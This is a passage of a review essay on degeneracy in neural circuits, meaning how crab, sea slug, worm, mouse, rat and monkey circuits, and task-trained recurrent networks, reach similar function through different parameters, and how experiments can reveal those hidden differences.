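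Regular rhythms made up 57 per cent of the segments and formed one continuous region of the map. Elsewhere, LP skipped cycles while PD kept bursting, LP fell silent, or both neurons fired without clear bursts. These abnormal patterns tended to change faster from one segment to the next.

The map lets researchers compare crashes in the same terms, but it doesn't show which conductances led to which crash. Heat affects nearly every current in every cell, so two crabs that crash differently must differ somehow, but the crash alone gives little indication of how. The map also omits the PY neurons, whose spikes are hard to identify when the rhythm is irregular.

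Extreme pH can also activate the chewing rhythm, which is often silent in a dissected ganglion. *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis, respond robustly* reports that a chewing-like rhythm appeared in 10 of 15 preparations at pH 8.8 or above, and in 4 of 15 at pH 6.1 or below. Preparations that showed it in one of these conditions were likely to show it in others, which suggests a lasting difference between the preparations. Because the chewing and pyloric circuits influence each other, an experimenter who sees the pyloric rhythm change in alkaline saline can't assume that the pyloric circuit alone is responsible.

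### Choosing a perturbation that discriminates

A model allows much more specific changes. Onasch and Gjorgjieva built 7,690 half-centre circuits from pairs of different model neurons, all alternating half a cycle apart. In one cell of each circuit, they lowered one of seven conductances to zero in 15 steps, or raised it to twice its value. At each step, a circuit scored 1 if its timing was unchanged, 0 if the alternation failed, and an intermediate value if the timing shifted. The circuit's stability was the average of these scores, so a circuit that kept its timing for nine steps and then failed would have a stability of 0.6.

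Raising the fast calcium conductance left most circuits almost unaffected, while lowering I_H disrupted most of them, usually by silencing the altered cell. Neither change would therefore be much use for telling circuits apart. Lowering the slow calcium conductance is much better at exposing hidden differences, because it gave scores spread fairly evenly from 0 to 1.

The scores for most pairs of perturbations were uncorrelated. A circuit that withstands the loss of one channel may therefore be no more likely than other circuits to withstand a change in a different channel, and a single test shows only a small part of how two circuits differ. However, raising the A-type potassium conductance and lowering the slow calcium conductance had similar effects on stability across circuits, probably because the two currents work at similar speeds in opposite directions. Using both tests would therefore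 give less information than using two unrelated ones.

Most perturbations that stopped the alternation silenced the cell the researchers had not perturbed. An experimenter who blocked a channel in one neuron and saw its partner fall silent might look for the cause in the wrong cell.

All 100 pyloric models described earlier tolerated changes to their synapses better than changes to their membrane conductances, but some tolerated more change than others. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic* maps two of them in detail. In one, nearly every tested pair of synaptic strengths gave a working rhythm, while in the other considerably fewer did.

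Inhibitory synapses like these saturate. As a synapse gets stronger, it pulls the receiving cell's voltage closer to the level at which the synaptic current stops, so each further increase in strength has less effect. This is one likely reason for the tolerance, and the paper cautions that excitatory circuits may behave differently. If two such circuits both survive a synaptic change, that is weak evidence that they match, because many dissimilar circuits would survive it too.

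The result depends on an automatic classifier that decided whether each simulated rhythm was pyloric. The modellers trained it on 1,200 examples they had labelled with help from experimentalists, and it was wrong 2 to 3 per cent of the time. They kept only models on which it was at least 95 per cent accurate. This selection may have excluded circuits that fail in unusual ways, but it is unlikely to explain a difference that appeared in every model.

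### Sea slugs that swim alike until an injury

Experiments on the sea slug *Tritonia* show that hidden differences can affect an animal's behaviour. The slug swims to escape predators by repeatedly flexing its whole body. Three types of neuron generate the swim, and two of them, C2 and VSI, send axons through a nerve that joins the left and right sides of the brain. In *Hidden synaptic differences in a neural circuit underlie differential behavioral susceptibility*, Sakurai, Tamvacakis and Katz (2014) cut this nerve and counted the flexions.

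The standard deviation in the number of flexions rose from 21 per cent of the mean before the cut to 64 per cent after it. Some animals could then hardly swim, while others lost about one flexion. Animals that underwent surgery without the cut showed no comparable increase in spread. The effect also varied among isolated brains when the researchers blocked the nerve. In one brain the number of VSI bursts fell from six to two, and in another from six to five.

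To explain the difference, Sakurai and colleagues looked at the connection from C2 to VSI. C2 must excite VSI for the swim to occur, and it contacts VSI on both sides of the brain. At the far end of VSI's axon, C2 mainly excites VSI. Near the cell body, it both excites and inhibits VSI, and the balance varies from animal to animal. Cutting the nerve leaves only the contacts near the cell body. Isolated brains with stronger inhibition there tended to lose more bursts, and the strength of inhibition accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in that loss.

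A correlation like this could arise from some other difference between the animals, so the researchers changed the inhibition with the dynamic clamp. In intact brains, extra inhibition did not change the average number of bursts. With the nerve blocked, it roughly doubled the loss of bursts, from about 25 to 58 per cent below normal. When the researchers cancelled some of the natural inhibition, the blocked brains returned to about their normal number of bursts. Because changing a single synapse could produce or prevent the vulnerability, this is strong evidence that the inhibition causes it.

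The synapse does have a detectable effect in healthy animals, though. Cancelling the inhibition in intact brains gave extra bursts in six of nine preparations. Added inhibition has no visible effect because VSI can still start its spikes at the far end of the axon, but reduced inhibition lets it fire from the near end as well. Sakurai and colleagues suggest that such differences could help explain why similar brain injuries affect people differently. That is plausible, but their evidence comes from one synapse in a small circuit.

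### How the route to a behaviour affects the next one

Requiring a circuit to switch between tasks also perturbs it. The sea slug *Aplysia* feeds with a grasping organ called the radula, which it closes on the backward stroke to swallow food and on the forward stroke to push out an object it rejects. *A brain-gut excitatory peptide/CCHamide homolog regulates satiation and motivational state transitions* distinguishes these two patterns by the timing of one motor neuron, B8.

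Different parameters can produce the same pattern in a neural circuit. In *Network Degeneracy and the Dynamics of Task Switching in the Feeding Circuit*, Wang, Weiss and Cropper (2019) found that how the feeding circuit produces the rejection pattern affects how quickly it can switch to swallowing. Two animals may therefore reject food in the same way but differ in how soon they are ready to eat.

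Modulators with lasting effects probably contribute to this. The review *Persistent modulatory actions and task switching in the feeding network of Aplysia* reports that modulation impedes the change from rejection to swallowing but promotes the reverse. *An Anticipatory Circuit Modification That Modifies Subsequent Task Switching* (Wang, Barry and colleagues, 2021) describes a peptide that worked against the pattern appropriate at the time of its release, and presents evidence that the benefit comes later, when the animal changes task. The peptide's immediate effect would have puzzled an experimenter who observed only the current pattern.

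Two animals with the same conductances and wiring may differ in switching time because of what each was doing a few minutes earlier, so experiments that compare mechanisms need to account for recent history.

### When the test changes the circuit

A perturbation can also change the mechanism it is supposed to identify. Heat moved the escape circuits of Morozova and colleagues slightly towards release when the artificial currents did not depend on temperature. One circuit went from a mixture of escape and release at 10 °C to pure release at 20 °C. A researcher who inferred its mechanism from its behaviour at 20 °C would have missed the role of escape at 10 °C.

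Compensation is a more serious problem in experiments long enough for the animal to adjust. The worm *C. elegans* changes its temperature-seeking behaviour after starvation. Brief manipulations of individual neurons had identified some as necessary for that change. Yeon, Takeishi and Sengupta (2021), in *Chronic vs acute manipulations reveal degeneracy in a thermosensory neuron network*, silenced the same neurons chronically and found that other mechanisms compensated, so the worms still changed their behaviour. The chronic experiment alone would make the neurons seem unimportant. The two results are compatible because the circuit normally uses these neurons but can compensate when they are silenced for long enough.

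Brief perturbations can leave lasting changes too. An abstract for a workshop, *individuality and redundancies*, reports that circuits in the crab's ganglion adapt over the long term to repeated doses of high potassium, but that the adaptation does not show in their activity once the experimenter restores normal saline. Experimenters commonly check that a circuit has recovered by returning it to its original conditions and looking for the original rhythm, but this check would miss such an adaptation. Repeating the perturbation is a better check, since a changed response would reveal it.

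A perturbation may separate two groups on average without showing which group a given animal belongs to. *Modulation by neuropeptides with overlapping targets* compared the effects of three peptides on the pyloric rhythm after removing the circuit's natural modulators. Across preparations, PROC produced a different output from CCAP and RPCH, whose outputs were indistinguishable from each other. But PROC's results overlapped so much with the others that the researchers could not reliably tell from a single recording which peptide they had applied.

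## Looking for degeneracy in vertebrate brains

Experimenters can find the same neuron, such as LP, in different crabs, but they can't do this in mice, and electrodes record from only a small fraction of the neurons involved in a mouse's behaviour. Researchers who study vertebrates therefore compare features that animals share, such as a cell type, the combined activity of many neurons, or a brain region.

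Differences between animals are easier to dismiss in vertebrates than in crabs, because the measurements may be noisy or the electrodes may have sampled different neurons in each animal. The animals may also follow different strategies, in which case they are not performing quite the same function.

### Two ways for a Purkinje neuron to burst

In *Robustness of Burst Firing in Dissociated Purkinje Neurons*, Swensen and Bean (2005) studied Purkinje neurons, large cells in the cerebellum, after isolating them from the brains of young mice. A one-millisecond pulse of current typically made a cell fire a burst of two or three spikes. To find which currents produced the second spike, they recorded a cell's burst, then replayed it in the same cell with a voltage clamp while blocking one type of channel. The current that disappeared was the one those channels had carried during the burst.

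Between the first two spikes, large inward sodium and calcium currents almost cancelled large outward potassium currents, leaving a small net inward current. Cells with very similar bursts had different mixtures of these currents, with the sodium current far larger than the calcium current in one cell and far smaller in another.

To test whether such a fine balance was fragile, Swensen and Bean added tetrodotoxin, a poison that blocks sodium channels. All seven cells still fired in bursts at a dose expected to block a quarter of the sodium current, and seven of ten did at a dose expected to block half. At three quarters, none of seven did. Some cells kept bursting at the half block because their first spike was lower and the voltage fell further after it. Potassium channels close faster at lower voltages, so the opposing current shrank too. This compensation took seconds at most and needed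 no new channels.

The researchers then studied mice that lack the gene for Nav1.6, one of the sodium channels in these cells. The density of sodium current was 49 per cent lower than in normal littermates, but 13 of 16 cells burst, compared with 18 of 19 from the littermates. These cells compensated for the loss in a different way:

| Between the first two spikes | Half the sodium current blocked for seconds | Nav1.6 absent throughout life |
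|---|---|---|
| Voltage | 5 mV lower | 4 mV higher |
| Calcium current | 19% smaller | 122% larger |
| Calcium-activated potassium current | 45% smaller | 85% larger |
| Purely voltage-dependent potassium current | 56% smaller | 31% smaller |

Removing calcium from the surrounding solution confirmed that normal and mutant mouse cells burst by different mechanisms. Six of seven normal cells burst more, because calcium entering a normal cell opens potassium channels that cancel the calcium's effect. Four of seven mutant cells burst less, and the other three did not change. Noise in the measured currents would not explain these opposite effects, because they come from a separate experiment.

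The bursts in mutant and normal cells were similar but not identical. In Swensen and Bean's figures, the first spike peaked at 41 millivolts in normal cells and 32 in mutants, and mutant cells needed a voltage 10 millivolts higher to start a spike. The mutation also seems to impair the steady firing of single spikes, which is what these neurons usually do, more than it impairs bursting. The mutant and normal cells are therefore degenerate for bursting, but not for everything a Purkinje neuron does.

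A deleted gene is also not natural variation. The sodium current was larger than the calcium current in 20 of 23 normal cells, so the reverse occurs in healthy mice but is uncommon. These counts are of cells, so we can't tell from them whether healthy mice differ from one another.

### Rats that select a sound in different ways

In *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024) looked for differences between healthy animals performing a whole task. They trained rats to listen to 1.3 seconds of clicks, about 40 a second, each from the left or right and high or low in pitch. In blocks of trials with one cue, the rat had to turn towards the side with more clicks and ignore pitch. In blocks with the other cue, it had to turn right if most clicks were high and left if most were low, so the same sounds could require opposite turns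 depending on the cue.

The researchers recorded from frontal brain areas of seven rats. They treated the firing rates of all the neurons recorded from a rat as one point in a space with one axis per neuron. While the rat listened, the point moved along a nearly straight line, the choice axis, and its position predicted which way the rat would turn. The line had almost the same direction in both contexts.

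Pagan and colleagues assumed that this line is an attractor, meaning that activity stays where it is along the line between clicks and returns to the line when something pushes it off. Near the line, the activity approximately follows

dr/dt = M × r

where r is the displacement from a resting point and M is a matrix. One eigenvalue of M is zero, which allows activity to rest anywhere along the line. The others have negative real parts, so any displacement off the line dies away. If a click pushes activity by a vector i, the lasting movement along the line is the dot product s · i. The selection vector, s, is the left eigenvector of M for the zero eigenvalue, and it measures how much of each kind of push the circuit turns into movement along the line.

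A rat that performs the task needs s · i to be larger when the click's feature matters than when it doesn't. The difference between the two contexts is

Δ(s · i) = s̄ · Δi + Δs · ī

where Δ is the change between contexts and a bar marks the average over both. The change in the push, Δi, can lie along the choice axis or at right angles to it, which gives three possible solutions. Here is an invented example with two dimensions, in which the first number in each bracket is the direction of the choice axis:

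| Solution | Push, relevant / irrelevant | Selection vector, relevant / irrelevant | Difference along the choice axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct input modulation | (1, 0) / (0, 0) | (1, 0.5) / (1, 0.5) | Immediate |
| Indirect input modulation | (0, 2) / (0, 0) | (1, 0.5) / (1, 0.5) | Gradual |
| Selection vector modulation | (0, 2) / (0, 2) | (1, 0.5) / (1, 0) | Gradual |

In every row, a relevant click ends up moving activity by 1 and an irrelevant one by 0, but the biology differs. Changes to the push could arise in sensory areas or on the way from them, while a change to the selection vector means that the area that makes the decision works differently in the two contexts. Any network that performs the task with such a line is a mixture of the three.

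Mante and colleagues had earlier trained recurrent neural networks on a visual version of the task, and the networks' activity resembled recordings from monkeys. Those networks appeared to work by selection vector modulation, which became the leading candidate for how the brain performs the task. Pagan and colleagues trained 1,000 networks, and most of them also ended up near that solution. But when they built networks with other mixtures, those resembled the recordings too. The resemblance was therefore not evidence for one solution over the others, because the analysis averaged over trials and ignored when each click occurred.

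The way a click's effect changes over time distinguishes some of the solutions. From the recordings, the researchers estimated how a single click moved activity along the choice axis over the next 0.65 seconds, and subtracted the effect in the irrelevant context from the effect in the relevant one. Direct input modulation should make this difference flat over time, while the two gradual solutions should make it rise. The slope varied widely between rats. It also varied between the two features in a single rat, and the slope for location did not predict the slope for pitch. Even assigning one mechanism to each rat may therefore be too coarse.

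The theory also predicts that, with a gradual solution, context should change how much early clicks affect the rat's choice, but not clicks just before the rat commits to a turn. Those come too late for the difference to develop. With direct modulation, context should affect early and late clicks equally. Pagan and colleagues estimated the weight of each 50-millisecond slice of sound from the choices alone, and compared how the effect of context changed over the trial with the slopes from the neurons. The correlation was −0.73, in the predicted direction.

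This is a good answer to the objection about noise. The neural measure used clicks from the first half of the sound and the behavioural measure used clicks from the second half, so random errors in one should be unrelated to errors in the other. But the correlation rests on only 14 points, two from each of seven rats. Within each feature, the correlation was −0.71, which with seven points did not reach the conventional threshold for significance.

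The match between each rat's neural slope and its choices also answers part of the objection about sampling. The recordings ranged from 54 neurons in one rat to 2,047 in another, and the electrodes were in one frontal area in five rats and in a different one in the other two. A poor sample would blur a rat's neural slope, but it is hard to see why it would make the slope track that rat's choices.

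The objection about strategy is stronger. All the rats were accurate and followed the same rule, unlike animals that use different rules to reach the same reward in a maze. But they differed in how much weight they gave to clicks at different times, and this difference shows in their behaviour. Their circuits are degenerate if the criterion is accuracy, but less so if it also includes this weighting.

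The timing test can't distinguish indirect input modulation from selection vector modulation, because both are gradual. Changes within the deciding area could also look like direct modulation if they were too fast for the recordings to resolve. Pagan and colleagues think this is unlikely for most of their rats, because the measured speeds varied smoothly from animal to animal.

### Similar population activity from different wiring

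A mixture of the three solutions still doesn't specify a circuit, as Pagan and colleagues acknowledge, because several patterns of connections could implement each solution. This is a general problem for work on neural populations. *A unifying perspective on neural manifolds and circuits for cognition* (Langdon, Genkin and Engel, 2023) describes two approaches to explaining behaviour. One looks for circuit elements and their connections, and the other looks for simple patterns in the activity of many neurons. When a few variables can describe that activity, researchers say it lies on a low-dimensional manifold.

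In *Linking neural manifolds to circuit structure in recurrent networks*, Pezon, Schmutz and Gerstner (2026) connected the two approaches in models of spiking neurons and found that circuits with fundamentally different structures can produce equivalent low-dimensional dynamics.

As a simplified example, suppose that two variables, x and y, describe the activity of a large network, and that neuron j receives the input a_j × x + b_j × y. Feedback through the connections drives x towards the average over all neurons of a_j times the neuron's firing rate, and y towards the same average with b_j. In one network, the pairs (a_j, b_j) lie evenly on a circle, so the neurons have a natural order, like the numbers on a clock. In the other, the pairs scatter in a round cloud, with no order and with strengths that vary from neuron to neuron. Neither arrangement favours any direction of x and y. If the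 feedback is strong enough and the firing rates level off at high input, activity in both networks settles at a fixed distance from zero and can rest at any angle, so both produce a ring on a graph of y against x.

However, the individual neurons differ. In the circular network, every neuron responds equally strongly to its preferred direction, while in the cloud some respond strongly and others hardly at all. A large enough random sample could reveal this difference even if most neurons go unrecorded. Pezon and colleagues similarly find that a circuit's structure limits both the dynamics of the population and the spread of properties among its neurons, and that these limits provide simple criteria for comparing models with recordings. In a conference abstract on the same work, Pezon (2024) reported using similarities between neurons' activity to retrieve the circuit structure of different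 artificial networks that performed the same simple task.

These results come from models, so they don't show that two mice with equivalent activity have different wiring. Few datasets include both activity and wiring from the same piece of brain, but *How do cortical networks generate repeating activity patterns?* describes a useful one from mouse visual cortex. The researchers expected groups of neurons that repeatedly fired together to be densely connected. In the reconstructed tissue, those neurons were not strongly connected and their wiring looked much like that of their neighbours, so someone who had only the activity data could easily have inferred the wrong circuit.

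A more modest aim is to find which features of the connections a given pattern of activity requires, and which are artefacts of fitting a model to too little data. *Identifying Connectivity Distributions from Neural Dynamics Using Flows* presents a method for doing this, tests it on simulated networks, and applies it to recordings from rat frontal cortex during decisions.

### Damage that causes no deficit

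Researchers who study people have a different source of evidence, the effects of brain damage. Price and Friston (2002), in *Degeneracy and cognitive anatomy*, explained that if either of two systems is enough for a task, losing one may not impair performance at all. So reading may normally involve a region even if someone can still read after damage to it.

Consider two regions, A and B, and four ways in which they might be related to a task:

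| Arrangement | Damage to A | Damage to B | Damage to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either A or B is enough | No deficit | No deficit | Deficit |
| Both are needed | Deficit | Deficit | Deficit |
| Only B is needed | No deficit | Deficit | Deficit |
| Neither is needed | No deficit | No deficit | No deficit |

Normal performance after damage to A rules out only the second row. Scans of healthy people don't show which row is correct either. If A and B are both active during the task, the scan fits the first two rows equally well, and it also fits the others if one or both regions are active without contributing to the task.

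Damage to both regions would distinguish the first row from the last, but strokes rarely destroy only the two regions of interest. Price and Friston therefore propose alternating between the two methods. A researcher might scan healthy people, find A and B active, then look for a patient with damage to A who still performs well and scan that patient during the task. If A is gone and B is active, then B and the other active regions are together enough for that person to do the task. The result suggests which patients to look for next.

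The argument becomes harder when people differ from one another. *Degenerate neuronal systems sustaining cognitive functions* (2004) distinguishes two cases. In one, a single brain has several systems for the same function, which may all be active or may stay latent until needed. In the other, each person has only one system, but different people have different ones. Suppose that six people in ten rely on region A alone and four on region B alone. Damage to A abolishes the ability in six and spares it in four, so the group's average falls by 60 per cent. The average would fall by the same amount if A contributed 60 per cent of the ability in everybody. Individual patients' scores distinguish these possibilities. An average scan would show both regions active although nobody uses both. Golowasch and colleagues found the same problem when they averaged conductances.

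The patient's brain may also have changed since the injury. If a scan shows that a region supports reading a year after a stroke, the region may have acquired that ability only after the stroke. Researchers can address this by studying a sudden, temporary loss of function from its onset.

### Recovery after an area is silenced

In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated at two timescales* (2022), Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues silenced the lateral intraparietal area, a region long associated with decisions, on one side of the brain in four monkeys. This biased the monkeys' choices. Although the neurons remained silenced, the bias faded quickly within a session and more gradually across sessions. The researchers inferred that unaffected areas had compensated.

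A test made only after recovery would make the silenced neurons seem unimportant, as with the worms that Yeon and colleagues studied. Averaging over a session can have a similar effect. If a bias of 20 percentage points fades steadily to zero over 300 trials, it averages only 5 points over a 600-trial session, a difference that noise could easily hide.

The early bias is evidence that the intact monkey uses the area, but it is not conclusive. Suddenly silencing one area deprives others of their usual input, which may disrupt them even if they don't need that input for the task. They may then recover by adjusting to the loss of input. In that case, the area never contributed to the decision, and the brief deficit was a side effect of silencing it.

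A lasting deficit is easier to interpret, but it may reveal little about the mechanism. When Pagan and colleagues silenced the frontal area on both sides in three of their rats, accuracy fell. This shows that the rats needed the area, but if the choice axis lies there, accuracy would fall under any of the three solutions.

Purkinje neurons also show why a recovered animal is a poor guide to how an intact one works. A researcher who studied only mice without Nav1.6 would conclude that bursting depends mainly on calcium current, but in most normal cells it depends on sodium current. The same may be true of a monkey whose bias has faded. If another area has taken over, silencing that area as well should bring the bias back, and the effect should be larger than that of silencing it in a monkey whose intraparietal area still works.

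## Comparing networks trained on the same task

Researchers know the weight of every connection in an artificial neural network and can record every unit without noise. They can also retrain the network many times from new random starting points. Each run gives another parameter set that meets the same criterion, so trained networks are well suited to measuring how much solutions differ.

Neuroscientists often train a recurrent network on a task that an animal performs, work out how the network solves it, and propose that solution as a hypothesis about the brain. They usually study only one network, so this approach relies on the assumption that a second training run would have produced much the same solution.

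### Shared dynamics, different geometry

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues tested that assumption in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019). They trained 2,880 networks per task, using 30 random starts for each combination of four architectures, two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of a penalty on large weights.

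In the 3-bit flip-flop task, each of three input channels occasionally sends +1 or −1, and the network must keep reporting the last value from each channel. A typical trained network has eight stable fixed points, which are states where activity stays constant when no input arrives, one for each possible combination of values. These points are arranged like the corners of a cube, and unstable states between them direct activity from one to another.

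The researchers first compared the geometry of the networks' activity by testing how well a linear transformation could align two networks' responses to the same inputs. The networks clustered by architecture, and in some comparisons a trained and an untrained network of the same type were more alike than two trained networks of different types. A high score on this measure is therefore weak evidence that two networks solve a task in the same way.

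The researchers then reduced each network to a graph of its fixed points, with arrows for the probability that activity starting near one would end at another. These graphs were nearly identical across architectures. Neural circuits in different crabs also have similar dynamics despite different parameters. However, the researchers discarded networks with an unusual number of fixed points, which made up less than 10 per cent of the total but were the most likely to work differently.

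Later studies found tasks on which networks' solutions varied more. *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023) reports a range of solutions, with only some networks using the phase of an oscillation to carry information.

### Measuring variation at three levels

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, looked for the conditions that make trained networks more or less alike. They trained 3,400 recurrent networks, 50 for each condition. Each network follows the rule

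h_t = tanh(W_h × h_{t−1} + W_x × x_t + b)

where h_t is the activity of all the units at time t, x_t is the input, W_h and W_x are the recurrent and input weights, and b is a set of biases. The tanh function keeps each unit's activity between −1 and 1. The standard network had 128 units and therefore 16,384 recurrent weights. Training stopped soon after a network's error fell below a threshold, so the 50 networks in a group performed about equally well.

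There were four tasks:

- **Flip-flop:** the memory task described above, with between 3 and 32 channels.
- **Delayed discrimination:** report which of two pulses was larger, when a delay separates them.
- **Sine wave generation:** oscillate at a frequency set by a constant input, like a central pattern generator.
- **Path integration:** keep track of a position from a stream of directions and speeds.

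Huang and colleagues measured variation in behaviour as the standard deviation of the 50 networks' errors on trials twice as long as those in training or, for the discrimination task, with twice the delay. This measure shows whether some networks fail more badly than others, but two networks that fail in different ways can have the same error.

To compare dynamics, they used Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA), which Ostrow and colleagues introduced in 2023. It has three steps:

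1. Record each network's activity over time, and describe each moment by the current activity together with activity from earlier moments.
2. Find the matrix A that best predicts the next moment from the present one.
3. Compare the two networks' matrices after rotating or reflecting one to match the other as closely as possible.

The distance is

d(A₁, A₂) = min over C of ‖A₁ − C × A₂ × C⁻¹‖

where C is any rotation or reflection, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Suppose that in one network an activity pattern keeps 90 per cent of its size from each step to the next, and a second pattern keeps 50 per cent. Another network with the same two rates has a distance of zero from it, even if different units carry the patterns. If both patterns in a third network keep 90 per cent, its distance from the first is 0.4.

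The weight measure is similar, except that C can only relabel the units, which is necessary because their numbering is arbitrary. In this kind of network the sign of a unit's activity is also arbitrary, but the measure does not allow for that. If you reverse the sign of every weight into and out of one unit, along with its bias, the network's output stays the same and the DSA distance is zero, but the weight distance is generally not zero. Some of the measured variation in weights therefore has no functional effect.

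As a check on DSA, Huang and colleagues split the recordings from a single network in two and compared the halves. The distance between halves was on average about a tenth of the distance between separately trained networks, so noise in the method does not explain the differences between networks.

### Harder tasks, larger networks and regularization

The researchers made tasks harder mainly by adding input and output channels. They also lengthened the delay in the discrimination task, and in another version required the network to report the size of the difference as well as its sign. All three changes had the same effects on the networks:

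| Change in training | Dynamics | Weights | Errors on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Stronger feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Larger network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Structural regularization | More alike | More alike | More alike |

Feature learning means that training reshapes a network's internal activity to suit the task. A network can instead learn lazily, relying on the random responses it had at the start while its weights barely move. Huang and colleagues found that harder tasks push networks towards feature learning. The weights then move further from their random starting points, so different networks can end up with weights that are further apart. To test this explanation, the researchers kept the task fixed and varied the strength of feature learning. Stronger feature learning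 again made the networks' dynamics more alike and their weights less alike.

Weight size may also contribute to the measured difference between networks. If all the weights in two networks double, the distance between the networks doubles, even though their patterns of connection are just as similar as before. Networks whose weights grow more during training would therefore tend to score as less alike.

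Stronger feature learning also made the networks' dynamics more similar on ordinary trials but their behaviour more variable on longer ones. Huang and colleagues suspect that the networks had fitted the training conditions too closely. The half-centre circuits were similar in that they alternated alike until a perturbation made them behave differently.

Increasing a network's size ordinarily makes its learning lazier, so the researchers held the strength of feature learning constant when they compared networks of different widths. Larger networks were more alike on every measure, but the weight result needs caution because the researchers divided the distance between weight matrices by the number of weights. If weights keep the same typical size, doubling the number of units doubles the distance between two unrelated matrices but quadruples the number of weights, so the score would halve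 even if the networks were no more alike. The results for dynamics and behaviour do not depend on this division.

Structural regularization adds a penalty to the training error. One version penalizes the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which drives many of them to zero. The other favours weight matrices that act through only a few patterns of activity. Huang and colleagues think that both remove features the task doesn't need, which leaves networks fewer ways to differ.

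The effects on dynamics and weights also appeared in networks trained to predict a chaotic system, and the effect of task difficulty appeared in a preliminary test of a second architecture. The geometry of the activity did not follow these trends, which fits the 2019 finding that geometry and dynamics can vary separately.

### Do harder tasks leave fewer solutions?

Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins predicted in 2024 that networks of a given size are more likely to be similar when trained on a harder task, because a harder task has fewer solutions. They call this the contravariance principle. It resembles the argument that each extra property a neuron must regulate leaves it less freedom to vary.

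Huang and colleagues describe their results as an empirical validation of the principle that harder tasks have fewer solutions. That is fair for dynamics, but the networks' weights varied more as tasks got harder. This doesn't refute the claim about the number of solutions, because a few solutions can be further apart than many. For example, the equation x² = 100 has only two solutions, which are 20 apart, while the infinitely many numbers between −1 and 1 never differ by more than 2. The data support a narrower principle, that harder tasks leave less variety in dynamics among the networks that training finds.

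Most of the added difficulty came from duplication. A 32-channel flip-flop is 32 copies of one memory problem, solved by a network of the same size. These experiments provide less evidence about tasks that are harder because they require several different kinds of computation.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, call the original principle informal and prove a version of it for feedforward networks, in which activity passes through a series of layers without feeding back. They show that if a linear transformation maps one network's activity onto another's in two adjacent layers, and the task is hard enough, then individual units in the earlier layer must also match, up to a change of scale. The reason is easiest to see for units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged, so that their response has a kink at zero. A linear transformation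 cannot remove or create a kink, so the kinks in the two networks must fall in the same places.

The share of units in the first network that have a match is at least

m / d

where d is the number of units in the layer, and m is the smallest number of kinked responses that any network of that design needs to reach the same error. If a task needs 90 and the layer has 100 units, at least 90 per cent must match. If the layer has 1,000 units, the guarantee falls to 9 per cent.

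A second theorem shows that if two such networks match linearly at the last layer, they also match at the earlier ones. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that some convergence between artificial networks and brains is probably inevitable.

That conclusion goes further than the theorems, which apply to networks with few spare units. Nothing in the animals described so far suggests that nervous systems are minimal, and many of their neurons have more types of channel than a single function would need. The theorems also don't explain the networks in the 2024 study, which are recurrent. A 128-unit network has far more units than a 3-bit memory requires, so it is not surprising that its weights can vary.

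### Solutions that ordinary training misses

Fifty networks trained on the same task may be similar because the task has few solutions, or because training keeps producing the same one. Training tends to produce solutions with a few simple parts, such as fixed points, which researchers call simplicity bias. Pagan and colleagues saw something like this bias in the networks they trained, most of which ended up near one solution.

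Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, looked for solutions that training would not otherwise reach. They trained a reference network in the usual way, then trained a second network on the same task with an added penalty that was high if a linear formula could predict the reference network's activity from the second network's. They then trained a third network to differ from both.

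The penalty ignores the part of the activity that drives the output, because networks that give the same correct output must share it. The prediction goes from the new network's activity to the old network's. If it went the other way, the new network could keep a copy of the old solution and add irrelevant activity, which would make it hard to predict without making it different.

The method produced different dynamics on all three tasks that the researchers tried:

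| Task | Usual solution | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Add up one of two noisy signals, depending on a cue | A line of nearly fixed points for each cue | Oscillations whose shape depends on the cue |
| 3-bit flip-flop | Eight stable fixed points in a cube | Oscillations around unstable fixed points |
| Remember an angle | A ring of stable states | A rotating pattern that keeps the angles in order |

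For comparison, Qian and Pehlevan trained 40 ordinary networks per task, with different random starts and initial weight sizes. In the first task, all 40 found the usual solution. A researcher who saw only those networks could easily have wrongly concluded that the task requires a line of fixed points.

The alternative networks usually performed worse than the ordinary ones under the training conditions, and their outputs on the flip-flop task had small but noticeable errors. Some did better under harder conditions. On the angle task, one clearly outperformed the ordinary networks when noise was high and the memory period was long, but clearly underperformed them when the memory load was low. So these networks do differ from the usual solution, but some solve the tasks only approximately, and a strict enough criterion would exclude them.

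The alternative solutions may also be unrealistic. In the first task, ordinary networks represent the signals steadily, resembling recordings from animals, and the alternatives don't. Qian and Pehlevan reply that researchers also need unrealistic solutions to find out why the simple ones match the brain when they do. That seems right, since a match is weak evidence if every solution would match.

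The method could also provide a stronger test of the contravariance principle than repeated training does. If harder tasks leave fewer solutions, alternatives should become more difficult to find as the task gets harder. Qian and Pehlevan suggest trying this with networks that must perform several tasks. Ideally, they would have penalized similar dynamics directly, but DSA takes too much computation to run throughout training. *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (2025) describes a version that needs less computation and might help.

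### Why a circuit might settle on one memory mechanism

If many solutions exist, something must select the ones that brains use. *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026) studies three pressures that might do this: keeping weights small, keeping activity low and resisting noise. In its simplest task, a network receives a pulse and must reproduce the pulse's size after a delay τ. The task doesn't constrain what the network does during the delay.

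Small weights favour a network that holds the value in one persistent pattern of activity throughout the delay. Ordinary training from small initial weights produces the same solution. Low activity favours a very different circuit, in which the signal passes through a chain of patterns and grows just before the network has to respond. This circuit is almost silent for most of the delay but needs many strong connections.

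Low activity conflicts with resistance to noise. Let x(t) be the activity at time t after a pulse of size 1, and let q(t) measure how much a small nudge to each unit at time t would change the final output. In a linear network the activity at any moment of the delay has to lead to an output of exactly 1, so

x(t) · q(t) = 1

for the whole delay. If the activity is small, the sensitivity must be large. Adding up the squared sizes of both over time gives

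E_x × E_q ≥ τ²

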